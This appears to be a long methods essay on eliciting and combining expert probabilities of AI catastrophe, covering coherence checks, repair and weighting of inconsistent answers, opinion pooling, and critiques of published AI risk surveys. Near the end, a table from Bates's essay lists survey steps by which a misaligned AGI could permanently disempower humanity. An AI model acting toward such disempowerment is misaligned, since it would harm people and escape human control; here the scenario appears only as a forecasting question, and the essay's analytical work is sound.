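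The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from toxic content to dangerous capabilities, over the five years to 2030. Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk they knew about. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage of another kind. The experts did this twice, first assuming no new safeguards and then assuming that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. For dangerous capabilities, the average probability of a catastrophe was 21.5% without new safeguards and about 12% with them.

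This format guarantees that the answers about each risk add up to 100%, but it may pull them towards equal shares of 20%. Someone who believes a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance, but moves a quarter of the way towards 20%, would say about 5%. Even with safeguards, the average estimate for catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks. All the experts used the same format, so the study can't show how much it affected these averages.

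The experts agreed on many questions but still differed sharply over how much probability to give to catastrophe when rating severity. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% chose the median itself. (A supplement gives the 60% threshold as 50%.) They applied this rule only to ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it.

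When people agree after feedback, they may have corrected a misunderstanding, found someone's argument convincing, or simply followed the majority. Anonymity removes the pressure to defer to a famous colleague, but everyone can still see where most answers lie. The written comments include some thoughtful revisions. On reflection, one expert assigned more responsibility to governments and regulators because only they can make standards binding. Another rejected the prevailing view that developers are primarily responsible for security flaws, arguing that it "doesn't reflect reality".

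The main paper does not report how ratings changed between rounds, so it is difficult to say how much effect the feedback had. To save time, the survey pre-filled each person's previous answers, which may have discouraged revision. Also, 58 experts left before the end. If those who disagreed with the majority were more likely to leave, agreement would have risen without anyone changing their mind. A comparison group that answered three times without feedback would have separated these effects from persuasion.

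Agreement can even create incoherence. In an earlier example, the average answers of two coherent people implied a 16-point coherence gap. If both people adopted those averages, they would agree completely, but each would have that gap. A Delphi study with conditional questions should therefore recheck each person's answers for coherence after every round.

The study itself can't be checked this way because the researchers asked for the risk with and without new safeguards, but not for the probability of the safeguards or the overall risk. They kept the description of the safeguards brief because they feared that a figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor people. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies as a result.

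### Ranges and measures of evidence

Some contradictions may arise because people have to give exact numbers for things they hardly know. In that case, a range would be more honest. The person in the first worked example might give 10% to 30% for the bad test result, 20% to 40% for catastrophe if it occurs, and 2% to 8% otherwise. The lowest overall risk consistent with these ranges is

0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 3.8%,

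and the highest is

0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.08 = 17.6%.

The stated 20% is still above the implied range, so the contradiction isn't just a result of false precision. But if the person also gave a range for the overall risk, such as 12% to 28%, the two ranges would overlap and the answers would no longer conflict. Ranges reduce inconsistency partly because a range is a weaker claim than a single number. Someone who answered "0% to 100%" every time would never be inconsistent, but their answers would provide no useful information.

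Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, goes further and argues that probability is poorly suited to questions where ignorance matters more than chance. His example is a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side is known to have a star, so the *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so its *Plausibility* is 4/6. Someone who judges from the visible sides alone would give a probability of 1/3.

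Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for the probability of an AI catastrophe, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers produce three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N).

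A 25% risk could then mean C = 0.25 and N = 0.75 from an expert who claims to know everything relevant, or C = 0.001 and N = 0.003 from one who knows almost nothing. Lohn points out that the skeptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration could have had the same Belief in catastrophe and differed only in how much evidence they saw against it.

This could make conditional answers easier to interpret. Suppose an expert starts with C = 0.05, N = 0.45 and I = 0.50, which gives a probability of 10%. A model then fails a safety test, and the expert moves to C = 0.05, N = 0.15 and I = 0.80. The probability rises to 25% because the test discredited some of the evidence for safety, although the evidence for catastrophe is no stronger. A single percentage would not show this, and a developer would want to know it because the right response might be to find better evidence of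 safety.

The method has serious difficulties, some of which Lohn acknowledges. Experts have less practice with these quantities than with probabilities and may judge them less accurately. There are also several ways to combine the answers. For two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, Lohn gets a combined Belief of 32%, 4.2% or 3%, depending on how he interprets the remaining 85% and 80% and which rule he uses.

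There is also no settled way to convert the three numbers back into a probability. For the expert with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, Lohn's formula gives 25%, but another common rule, which divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, gives 49.9%. There are also rival rules for updating Belief and Plausibility when a condition comes true, whereas probability has one standard rule, the ratio formula. This is a disadvantage for conditional questions, because two analysts could start from the same expert's answers and disagree about what a failed test implies.

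Lohn knew of no previous attempt to use Belief and Plausibility for AI risk. His extra questions would be easy to add to an ordinary survey, and researchers could then check whether the experts with large coherence gaps also report the most ignorance.

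## Adjusting and weighting inconsistent answers

After a survey closes, researchers can't ask respondents which of their conflicting answers they meant. But they can use a fixed rule to make the answers consistent, or give less weight to respondents who contradicted themselves.

### The nearest coherent answers

*Coherent approximation* replaces a person's answers with the closest set of numbers that obeys the rules of probability. In an early test, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked undergraduates for the chances of various weather events (*Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*). None of the students gave coherent answers, but the method produced coherent ones close to what they had said.

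The usual measure of closeness is the sum of the squared changes. Take the person in the first worked example, whose stated P(U) was 10 points above the implied one, and hold P(c) at 20%. The repaired answers must satisfy

P(U) = 0.2 × P(U|c) + 0.8 × P(U|not c).

The sum of squares is smallest when each answer changes in proportion to its coefficient in this equation. If P(U) falls by k, P(U|c) rises by 0.2k and P(U|not c) by 0.8k. Together these changes narrow the gap by k + 0.04k + 0.64k = 1.68k. Closing the 10-point gap therefore requires k to be 10/1.68, or about 6 points.

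| Answer | Stated | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| P(U) | 20% | 14.0% |
| P(U\|c) | 30% | 31.2% |
| P(U\|not c) | 5% | 9.8% |

P(U|not c) moves four times as far as P(U|c) only because the crux is four times as likely not to happen as to happen. The adjustment doesn't depend on which answer the person thought hardest about. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues note that least squares finds the most likely true beliefs if every stated answer is a coherent belief plus random noise of the same typical size. That assumption fits poorly if someone spent an hour on P(U) and a minute on everything else.

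The problem is harder if P(c) can change too, because the equation then multiplies unknowns together. With P(c) fixed, any blend of two coherent sets of answers is also coherent, so exactly one coherent set is nearest to the original answers. The usual proofs of this no longer apply when P(c) can change, because a blend can then be incoherent, as with the two coherent people whose averages implied a 16-point gap. A computer then has to search for the nearest coherent set. In this example, letting P(c) change makes little difference, and the search gives 21.3% for P(c), 31.2% for P(U|c), 9.6% for P(U|not c) and 14.2% for P(U). In a survey with many cruxes, the adjusted answers would have to satisfy many such equations at once.

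Conditional answers also lose the guarantee that the repaired forecasts will score better whatever happens. If no catastrophe occurs, the answers in the table earn a slightly lower quadratic penalty than the original ones. If the bad test result and the catastrophe both occur, their penalty is 1.85 instead of 1.77. (The rival forecaster in the earlier scoring table does win in every case, but that forecaster's answers are not the nearest coherent ones.)

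One way to restore the guarantee is to rewrite the conditional answers as unconditional ones. The person's answers imply a 6% chance of catastrophe with the crux and a 4% chance of catastrophe without it. These should add up to the stated 20% overall chance of catastrophe, but they total 10%. Least squares moves each of the three numbers by 3.3 points, to 9.3%, 7.3% and 16.7%. Dividing 9.3% by the 20% chance of the crux gives 47%. The same rule applied to the same opinions therefore gives a 31% or a 47% risk of catastrophe after a bad test result, depending on whether the researcher writes them as conditional or unconditional probabilities.

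### Distances for tiny probabilities

Squared distance treats a change from 0.1% to 1.1% as no larger than one from 30% to 31%, although the first multiplies the risk by eleven. The main alternative that Hess and Levine examine is the *binary KL divergence*. For a stated answer q and a repaired answer p, it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the extra penalty a forecaster should expect under a logarithmic scoring rule for announcing q when the right probability is p. It is large when q is tiny and p is many times bigger.

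Suppose a skeptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% overall, 5% if a crux happens and 0.05% if it doesn't, and gives the crux a 20% chance, P(c). The implied overall risk is 1.04%, about ten times the stated one. The table shows these answers adjusted to be consistent, with P(c) fixed, using three measures of distance. The last measure is squared distance in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), the scale Potash used to measure coherence gaps.

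| Answer | Stated | Squared distance | KL divergence | Squared distance in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(U) | 0.1% | 0.97% | 0.70% | 0.36% |
| P(U\|c) | 5% | 4.8% | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| P(U\|not c) | 0.05% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.04% |

Squared distance raises the skeptic's overall estimate almost tenfold and sets the probability of catastrophe without the crux to zero, which is the kind of answer the researchers in the adversarial collaboration discarded as a mistake. Using log-odds spreads the correction more evenly between the two conflicting answers. For unconditional forecasts, adjusting with either of the first two distances is guaranteed to improve the score under that distance's own scoring rule, but adjusting with the third is not. Researchers can't use any of the three to determine whether this skeptic's real view is closer to 0.1% or to 1%.

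### How much repair improves accuracy

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues tested least-squares repair on five panels that forecast share prices, economic indicators, two basketball games, and house prices and pollution in Houston. Each person judged 10 simple events and 24 compound ones, such as one event happening without another. The table shows average Brier scores. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

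| Panel | People | As stated | Each person repaired | Simple average of the panel | Whole panel repaired together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston housing and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

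Repairing each person's answers separately lowered the penalty by 9% to 19%, but some improvement was mathematically guaranteed because the forecasts were all unconditional. A more persuasive measure is how much higher the average probability was for events that happened than for events that didn't. Repair increased this difference in all five panels, and in the share-price panel it rose from 6.4 to 10.9 percentage points.

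Even after individual repair, the share-price panel did worse than someone who said 50% every time. In four of the five panels, averaging people's inconsistent forecasts worked better than repairing each person's. The last column gives results for the method that finds the one coherent set of forecasts closest to everyone's answers at once. This method improved on the simple average by 3% to 14%.

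The 2008 paper *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* emphasises that the method also lets experts skip questions they feel unable to answer. It reports "competitive forecasting gains" over rival methods on real forecasts.

A researcher with several respondents must also decide whether to repair each person's answers before combining them, combine them and then repair the result, or do both at once. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) distinguishes these three approaches. For conditional answers, repairing first seems safer. Averaging the answers of the two coherent people mentioned above gives a 41% probability of catastrophe, and a least-squares repair of those averages would lower it to 30%, even though neither person's answers needed repair.

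### Giving consistent people more weight

*Coherence weighting* uses inconsistency as a sign of who is less reliable. A common formula gives each person the weight

w = e^(−βd),

where d is the distance from their answers to the nearest coherent set, and β sets how severely the method punishes inconsistency. If β is zero, everybody counts equally. At β = 10, the person in the first worked example counts for 46% as much as someone who is perfectly coherent, and at β = 100 for less than a thousandth as much.

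This formula comes from Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*. They applied their method to nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, made by about 16,000 people. Weighting people by credibility produced significantly more accurate combined forecasts than coherent approximation with equal weights did. They measured credibility in two ways, by coherence and by closeness to the consensus. The second measure would be questionable for a panel about AI risk.

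*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) reports smaller but more revealing experiments. Fifty-eight psychology students estimated the probability of four related statements on each of 60 topics. On one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. One group saw the four statements on a topic together. The other group judged one statement on every topic before returning to any topic for the next statement.

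*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data and found that coherence weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with equal weights. That is the best result from many combinations of formula, severity and group size, so a researcher who had to choose one in advance should expect a smaller reduction.

Weighting helped more when the related statements were far apart. Someone who knows that Armstrong was the first person on the moon will give consistent answers an hour apart without trying, while someone who is guessing will probably forget the earlier guess. When the statements are together, even someone who is guessing can make the probabilities add up. Coherence on one topic was also a poor guide to accuracy on the others, and it hardly helped at all in the group that saw related statements together.

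Collins and colleagues also extended the method to conditional probabilities, apparently for the first time. They used data from four earlier experiments in which 2,858 people read about two species of turtle that look identical but carry certain genes at different rates. Some were told how common each species was and how often it carried each gene, and had to work out, for instance, how likely a turtle with a given gene was to belong to a given species. Weighting reduced the average error by up to 38%. With very severe weights, larger groups sometimes did worse because they were more likely to include one of four people who had answered 50% to everything. Those answers were perfectly coherent but wrong by about 25 percentage points on average.

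None of these studies concerned AI catastrophe, and the reasons weighting worked in them apply only weakly to it. On the moon question, consistency showed who knew the answer, but nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The turtle task supplied the numbers needed to calculate the right answer, so people who followed the probability rules got it right. A forecaster judging AI risk still has to estimate P(c) and P(U|c), even if they follow the same rules perfectly.

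Coherence weighting would also tend to favour people who think the risk is low. The skeptic in the earlier table gave an overall estimate that differed by a factor of ten from the one implied by their other answers, but the gap was only about one percentage point. At β = 10 the skeptic keeps 92% of full weight, while the person in the first worked example, whose stated and implied estimates differ only by a factor of two, keeps 46%. Measuring distance in log-odds would reverse this ranking. A researcher could therefore raise or lower a panel's combined estimate of the risk of catastrophe by choosing a different scale.

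### Random error and shared bias

Whether collecting more answers helps depends on what causes the inconsistencies. In Costello and Watts's account, described earlier, people have coherent underlying beliefs but misread some of the cases they recall. Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed a rival account in 2020, the *Bayesian sampler*, in which people also have coherent beliefs but imagine only a few cases, then sensibly hedge their answers because a small sample is unreliable.

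Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, set out the formulas. If a person's underlying belief is p, the number of imagined cases is N and the strength of the hedging is b, the average answer is

(Np + b)/(N + 2b),

and the variance of the answers is Np(1 − p)/(N + 2b)². With N = 10 and b = 1, someone whose underlying belief is 1% will say 9.2% on average, with a typical random error of 2.6 points. Averaging a hundred such answers reduces the random error to about a quarter of a point. The average stays at 9.2%, because the hedging pushes every answer in the same direction.

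Experiments on people support a shift of this kind, though not this particular size. The probability of A, plus that of B without A, minus that of "A or B", should be zero. People's answers typically give a positive total, as expected if each answer is too high by a similar amount, since the sum adds two answers and subtracts only one. The excess is about twice as large for sums that add two more answers than they subtract, and close to zero for sums that add and subtract the same number. Both accounts predict this pattern, so it can't show which is right.

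A shift like this is hard to detect with the law of total probability. The table applies the formula to a coherent person who thinks a bad test result would triple the risk. It assumes that conditional and unconditional answers shift in the same way.

| | Underlying belief | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| P(c) | 20% | 25% |
| P(U\|c) | 3% | 10.8% |
| P(U\|not c) | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| P(U) | 1% | 9.2% |
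| P(U) implied by the first three | 1% | 9.3% |

The overall risk is nine times too high and the test looks almost uninformative, yet the coherence gap is only a tenth of a percentage point. Coherent approximation would leave these answers practically unchanged, and coherence weighting would give the person nearly full weight. The answers also look anchored, although the formula treats each question separately. (As with the Costello and Watts account, skeptics who say 0.1% can't be subject to an effect this strong.)

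Random error is easier to deal with. If each probability other than P(c) has a typical error of 5 points, a coherent person will show a typical coherence gap of about 6.5 points, so the 10-point gap in the first worked example could easily be noise. Asking each question four times and averaging the answers would halve the typical gap, provided the person did not remember and repeat their earlier answers.

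### Evidence from language models

Researchers can run this test properly on language models, because they can ask each question without the model seeing the others. Potash gave seven models short sets of records and compared their direct answers with the ones implied by the law of total probability. In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The models had to estimate the chance of closure (the correct answer was 30.7%), the chance that one of the sources, a gazette, was careful rather than careless (25.8%), and the chance of closure if the gazette was careful (11.4%) and if it was careless (37.4%).

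The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. In log-odds, the least coherent model's average gap was about 4.5 times the most coherent model's.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random error from contradictions that persist. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Gemini's gaps persisted across wordings and, as with most of the models, differed from question to question, so subtracting a fixed amount from every answer would not remove them.

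Within every model, questions with larger gaps also had larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Errors were two to five times as large where the gap was big as where it was small. Potash notes that part of this relationship is mathematically necessary, because any gap implies a minimum error. That part may be substantial, since independent, normally distributed errors of equal size in the two answers would alone produce a rank correlation a little under 0.4. Some questions are also harder than others, which would make both the errors and the gaps larger.

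The gap between a model's direct answer and the one implied by its conditional answers did not show which to trust. When the gap was large, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Across all questions, it was closer less than half the time for every model. An analyst who always replaced experts' direct estimates with ones calculated from their conditional answers would be assuming that the calculated estimates are more accurate, which was not generally true for these models.

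For human experts, the study suggests treating a large gap as a reason to revisit a particular answer. It provides less support for giving some experts more weight than others, because its correlations compare different questions put to the same model. The more coherent of the seven models tended to be more accurate, but seven is a small sample and there were exceptions. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but Gemini's average error was 0.73 in log-odds and GLM's was 0.41.

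The questions were also much easier than questions about catastrophe. The prompt contained all the relevant evidence, each question had an exact answer, and Potash kept only items whose target probabilities were between 10% and 90%. An expert who estimates a 0.1% chance of extinction has none of these advantages and will probably remember giving that estimate.

### Who gets left out

Some researchers may prefer to drop inconsistent respondents, which is an extreme form of weighting. This could change the makeup of the panel. Collins and colleagues cite evidence that superforecasters are more coherent than other forecasters, and in the AI risk studies superforecasters have been much less worried than the specialists. If specialists fail the consistency check more often because they are less used to probabilities, dropping inconsistent respondents will lower the panel's estimate for reasons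 unrelated to AI.

Suppose ten generalists put the risk at 1% and ten specialists put it at 20%, for an average of 10.5%. If one generalist and five specialists fail a coherence check and are excluded, the average falls to 7.8%. The excluded specialists may be the people who know the most about AI but are weakest at arithmetic.

It is uncertain how often this happens to experts. In the survey of economic forecasts, the researchers removed similar shares of economists, AI experts and superforecasters, but only after letting them correct their answers. They removed a much larger share of the public, so selection by numeracy would be a much bigger concern in a mixed sample. A researcher can check for it by comparing the uncorrected answers of people who passed with those of people who failed. If the two groups disagree about the risk, a researcher who drops one of them is also choosing whose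 views to count.

### Whether the numbers have any basis

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would regard most of this effort as misplaced. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction from AI. The first is to count similar past events, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of events for AI. The second is to calculate the risk from theory, as astronomers do for asteroids using physics and the record of smaller impacts, but no such theory describes AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's judgment, which we might trust if the forecaster had a good record.

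They doubt that a track record could ever show skill at forecasting very small probabilities. If two forecasters knew the true probability of everything, but one never gave a forecast below 1%, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would have the better Brier score. Someone who overstates tiny risks a thousandfold could therefore have an excellent record. They also don't expect combining forecasts to help, since most forecasters may share the same biases.

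This is a serious objection to repaired probabilities in particular. Coherent approximation makes a set of guesses look more rigorous without adding any evidence about AI, and a regulator who sees 14.0% may not realise that it was calculated from contradictory answers. Under the Bayesian sampler model, sincere people could also overstate a small risk while remaining almost perfectly coherent.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that unique events can have probabilities in principle. They think that forecasts of AI milestones, which would include many cruxes, can be useful. Their objection therefore applies much more strongly to P(U) and P(U|c) than to P(c), which researchers can score within a few years.

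A reader's reply below the essay points out that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restricting AI development. The essay maintains that such restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. The essay favors policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why governments shouldn't also check that those policies would be good enough if the risk were high.

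A government's decision about a safety rule implies a judgment about the risk, even if no one writes down a number. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. On those figures alone, the rule is worth having if the risk is above 0.1%, so a government that rejects it on grounds of cost is acting as if the risk were lower. Even a rough estimate can be useful if it is far from that threshold. If an expert's answers imply a risk of 10% by one calculation and 20% by another, the rule is worth having either way. The skeptic who said 0.1%, and whose other answers imply 1.04%, is right on the threshold by one calculation and well above it by the other. No formula for adjusting these answers can settle which of them the government should use.

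## Combining conditional answers from several experts

In an earlier example, averaging the answers of two coherent people produced a 16-point coherence gap. The gap can be far larger with medians, which many AI risk surveys report.

### Three coherent people and an incoherent median

Suppose three experts answer questions about a crux and a catastrophe. The last column follows from the other three columns by the law of total probability, so all three experts are coherent.

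| Expert | P(c) | P(U\|c) | P(U\|not c) | P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 1% | 9.9% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 1% | 9.1% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 1% | 81.1% |
| Median | 90% | 90% | 1% | 9.9% |

The median P(U) is 9.9%, but the other three medians imply a value of 81.1% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01). Coherence weighting would not remove this inconsistency, because it would give all three people full weight.

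The gap arises because the middle answer comes from different people on different questions. Two of the three experts think the crux is likely and two think it would be very dangerous, but only C thinks both.

Someone who saw only the bottom row could draw several wrong conclusions. Calculating P(c) from the other three medians gives 10%, although most of the panel said 90%. If the survey had not asked for P(U|not c), the formula from the adversarial collaboration would give −711%, and a researcher might suspect that the panel had misunderstood the task. The crux multiplies A's estimate of the risk by nine and raises B's and C's by only about a tenth, but the medians make the ninefold increase, from 9.9% to 90%, look typical of the panel.

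Means cause less error here, but they can also mislead. The mean P(U) is 33.4%, while the mean P(c) and the mean P(U|c), both 63.3%, imply 40.5%. The gap depends on whether the people who think the crux is likely also think it is dangerous. Multiplying the two means gives too high a total if they tend to find it less dangerous, as here, and too low a total if they tend to find it more dangerous, as in the two-person example.

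### Averaging the joint probabilities

The remedy is to combine whole sets of answers. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews the main methods. The simplest is *linear pooling*, an ordinary average with equal or unequal weights.

To keep the result coherent, the researcher should average probabilities of joint outcomes, such as "the crux happens and so does the catastrophe", and calculate the conditional probabilities afterwards. A and B each give that outcome 9%, and C gives it 81%, so the average is 33%. The average probability of the crux is 63.3%. The pooled conditional probability is therefore

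P(U|c) = 33 / 63.3 = 52%,

not the 63% that comes from averaging the three conditional answers. In general, with equal weights, it is

sum of each person's P(c)P(U|c) / sum of each person's P(c).

So each person's conditional answer counts in proportion to the probability they gave the crux. A gets 5% of the weight, while B and C get 47% each.

A's view of what the crux would mean gets less weight because A thought the crux unlikely. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking that each expert is equally likely to have the right picture of the world. If the crux then happens, A's picture looks much less likely to be right, because A had given the crux only a 10% chance. The outsider should then rely mainly on B and C, which the 52% reflects.

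The simple mean of 63% is the average answer the same three people would give if asked again after the crux had happened, provided they all updated as they said they would. Both figures are useful, but only the 52% is consistent with the panel's average P(c) and P(U).

Linear pooling can also make a crux look informative when none of the experts thinks it is. Two events are *independent* if learning whether one happens doesn't change the probability of the other, and *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* notes that linear pools usually fail to preserve independence. For example, the crux might be whether AI completes month-long research projects by 2028. One expert gives this an 80% chance and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% whether or not it happens. Another gives it a 20% chance and puts the risk at 1% either way. With equal weights, the pooled risk is 16.2% if the crux happens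 and 4.8% if it doesn't.

Neither expert would change their estimate, yet the pooled risk is more than three times as high with the crux as without it. The outsider has good reason to respond to the result, which would suggest that the more worried expert understands AI better. But a report would be wrong to present this difference as the experts' view of the crux.

### Averaging odds, and learning that the crux has happened

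*Geometric pooling* multiplies people's probabilities for each joint outcome, takes a root (the cube root for three people with equal weights), and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For a single yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

A, B and C give catastrophe odds of 9, 1/9 and 9 if the crux happens. The product of these odds is 9, and its cube root is 2.08, or a probability of 67.5%. Pooling the full sets of joint probabilities and then conditioning on the crux gives the same probability.

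This agreement is the main attraction of geometric pooling. If the crux happens and all three experts update as they said they would, pooling their new answers gives the figure the panel announced in advance. With linear pooling and fixed weights, the panel would have announced 52% and then moved to 63%, even though each expert had updated as promised. Statisticians call a rule *externally Bayesian* if updating before pooling gives the same result as updating afterwards, as Wagner (2010) explains in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*. According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), geometric pools whose weights add up to one have this property, and they are the only rules in a broad class that do.

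The drawback is that the pooled risk estimate depends on what else the survey asks. A researcher who asked the three experts only for P(U) and pooled their odds would report 26.5%. If the researcher also asked about the crux and pooled the joint probabilities, the result would be 39.0%, even though the experts' beliefs were the same. Linear pooling gives 33.4% in both cases. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula can avoid both this problem and the one about updating. It also mentions the reply that a panel's combined probabilities needn't behave like one person's beliefs.

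| Method | P(c) | P(U\|c) | P(U) reported | P(U) implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of each answer | 90% | 90% | 9.9% | 81.1% |
| Mean of each answer | 63.3% | 63.3% | 33.4% | 40.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds for each answer | 67.5% | 67.5% | 26.5% | 45.9% |
| Linear pool of joint probabilities | 63.3% | 52.1% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Geometric pool of joint probabilities | 57.1% | 67.5% | 39.0% | 39.0% |

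P(U|not c) is 1% under every method. Only the methods in the last two rows give coherent results, because they combine whole sets of answers. Using odds doesn't help if the researcher still pools the answers to each question separately.

The choice between the last two rows is less clear. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that when experts start from different beliefs, it isn't appealing to require that pooling before updating give the same result as pooling after. The example partly supports this view, because geometric pooling still gives A equal weight on what follows the crux after A was badly wrong about the crux's probability. However, *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain conditions, averaging the forecasts of different well-calibrated people gives an underconfident result. For AI risk surveys, linear pooling seems the better default,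 mainly because adding a crux to the survey can't change the headline figure.

### Averages in the published studies

The Conditional Trees study shows that averaging each quantity separately can produce numbers that are inconsistent with each other. On the crux about AI shutting many people out of services, the superforecasters' average P(c) was 16% and their average relative risk was 13.4. No single person could coherently hold both, since learning that an event with a 16% chance has happened can multiply another probability by at most 6.25 (1/0.16).

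Nearly all of that 13.4 comes from the one superforecaster whose estimate would rise a hundredfold. The other seven gave the crux an 18% chance on average, and their relative risks averaged 1, so nobody on the panel had a relative risk of 13.4. If those seven had all given the crux exactly an 18% chance and left their risk estimates unchanged, a linear pool of the joint probabilities would raise the panel's risk from 0.25% to about 0.31%, a factor of 1.2.

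The study's other top-ranked crux, in which AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds ineffectually, has the same problem. Its average relative risk is 23, but its P(c) of 6% allows at most 17. The table with these figures uses the geometric mean of odds for P(c) but the ordinary mean for relative risk.

McCaslin and colleagues warn in a footnote to their diagram of the experts' views that its probabilities don't reproduce the study's informativeness scores, because the researchers scored each person separately and then averaged the scores. The experts had also answered different sets of questions. To get a risk for each branch, the researchers multiplied the whole group's average P(U) of 17% by the average relative risk among those who had answered questions about that crux.

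The difference can be large. A crux's score is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that they should expect the answer to remove. For the crux about exclusion from services, the experts' averages are 17% for P(U), 37% for P(c) and 1.9 for relative risk. A single expert with those views would give the crux a score of about 10%, but the experts' actual scores averaged 1.26%. Averaging the experts' own scores is the right way to judge how informative they find a crux. But the diagram is more eye-catching, and a reader who skips the footnote will overestimate how much the experts expect to learn by a factor of about eight.

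The superforecasters' tree with 16 scenarios has a subtler version of the fault. The researchers averaged the scenarios' probabilities separately from the risks within them, which gave an overall risk of 0.94%. They described this as the average P(U) in that survey and attributed the rise from 0.25% to two people's revisions. But those revisions bring the average to about 0.8% at most, even if the one superforecaster who didn't take part had put the risk at zero. The rest of the rise probably comes from the separate averaging.

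Surveys that report only medians also may not show how much a typical expert's forecast changes under a condition. After the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median extinction forecast more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI, but the typical superforecaster may have raised their own forecast by a quite different factor. Checking this would require each forecaster's pair of answers, with and without the assumption.

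### The "Dissolving AI Risk" dispute

The largest disagreement over pooling in this field concerns Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which won a $25,000 third prize in the 2023 AI Worldviews Contest. Open Philanthropy noted that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions adapted Carlsmith's premises and assumed that AGI had been invented. The table shows the geometric mean of the odds for each question, converted back to a probability.

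| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Everyone | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gains the means to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
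| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct answer | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The third step is there because the essay concerned only AI that escapes human control, not AI that people misuse.

Bates objected to multiplying six averages, because this ignores how uncertain each one is. The essay instead used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why we see no aliens. For each of the six steps, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers together. It did this 5,000 times.

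About half of the resulting products were below 3%, while around 5% of them were 50% or more. The geometric mean of their odds corresponded to about 1.6%, which became the essay's headline estimate. Low answers have such a strong effect because later steps can't raise the product. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, but that there are a few possible worlds where it is terrifying.

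Several commenters replied that the right summary of such a distribution is its arithmetic mean, which was about 9.7%. One gave the example of a game that you win if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. At 25%, a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 9%, which would lead you to refuse the bet.

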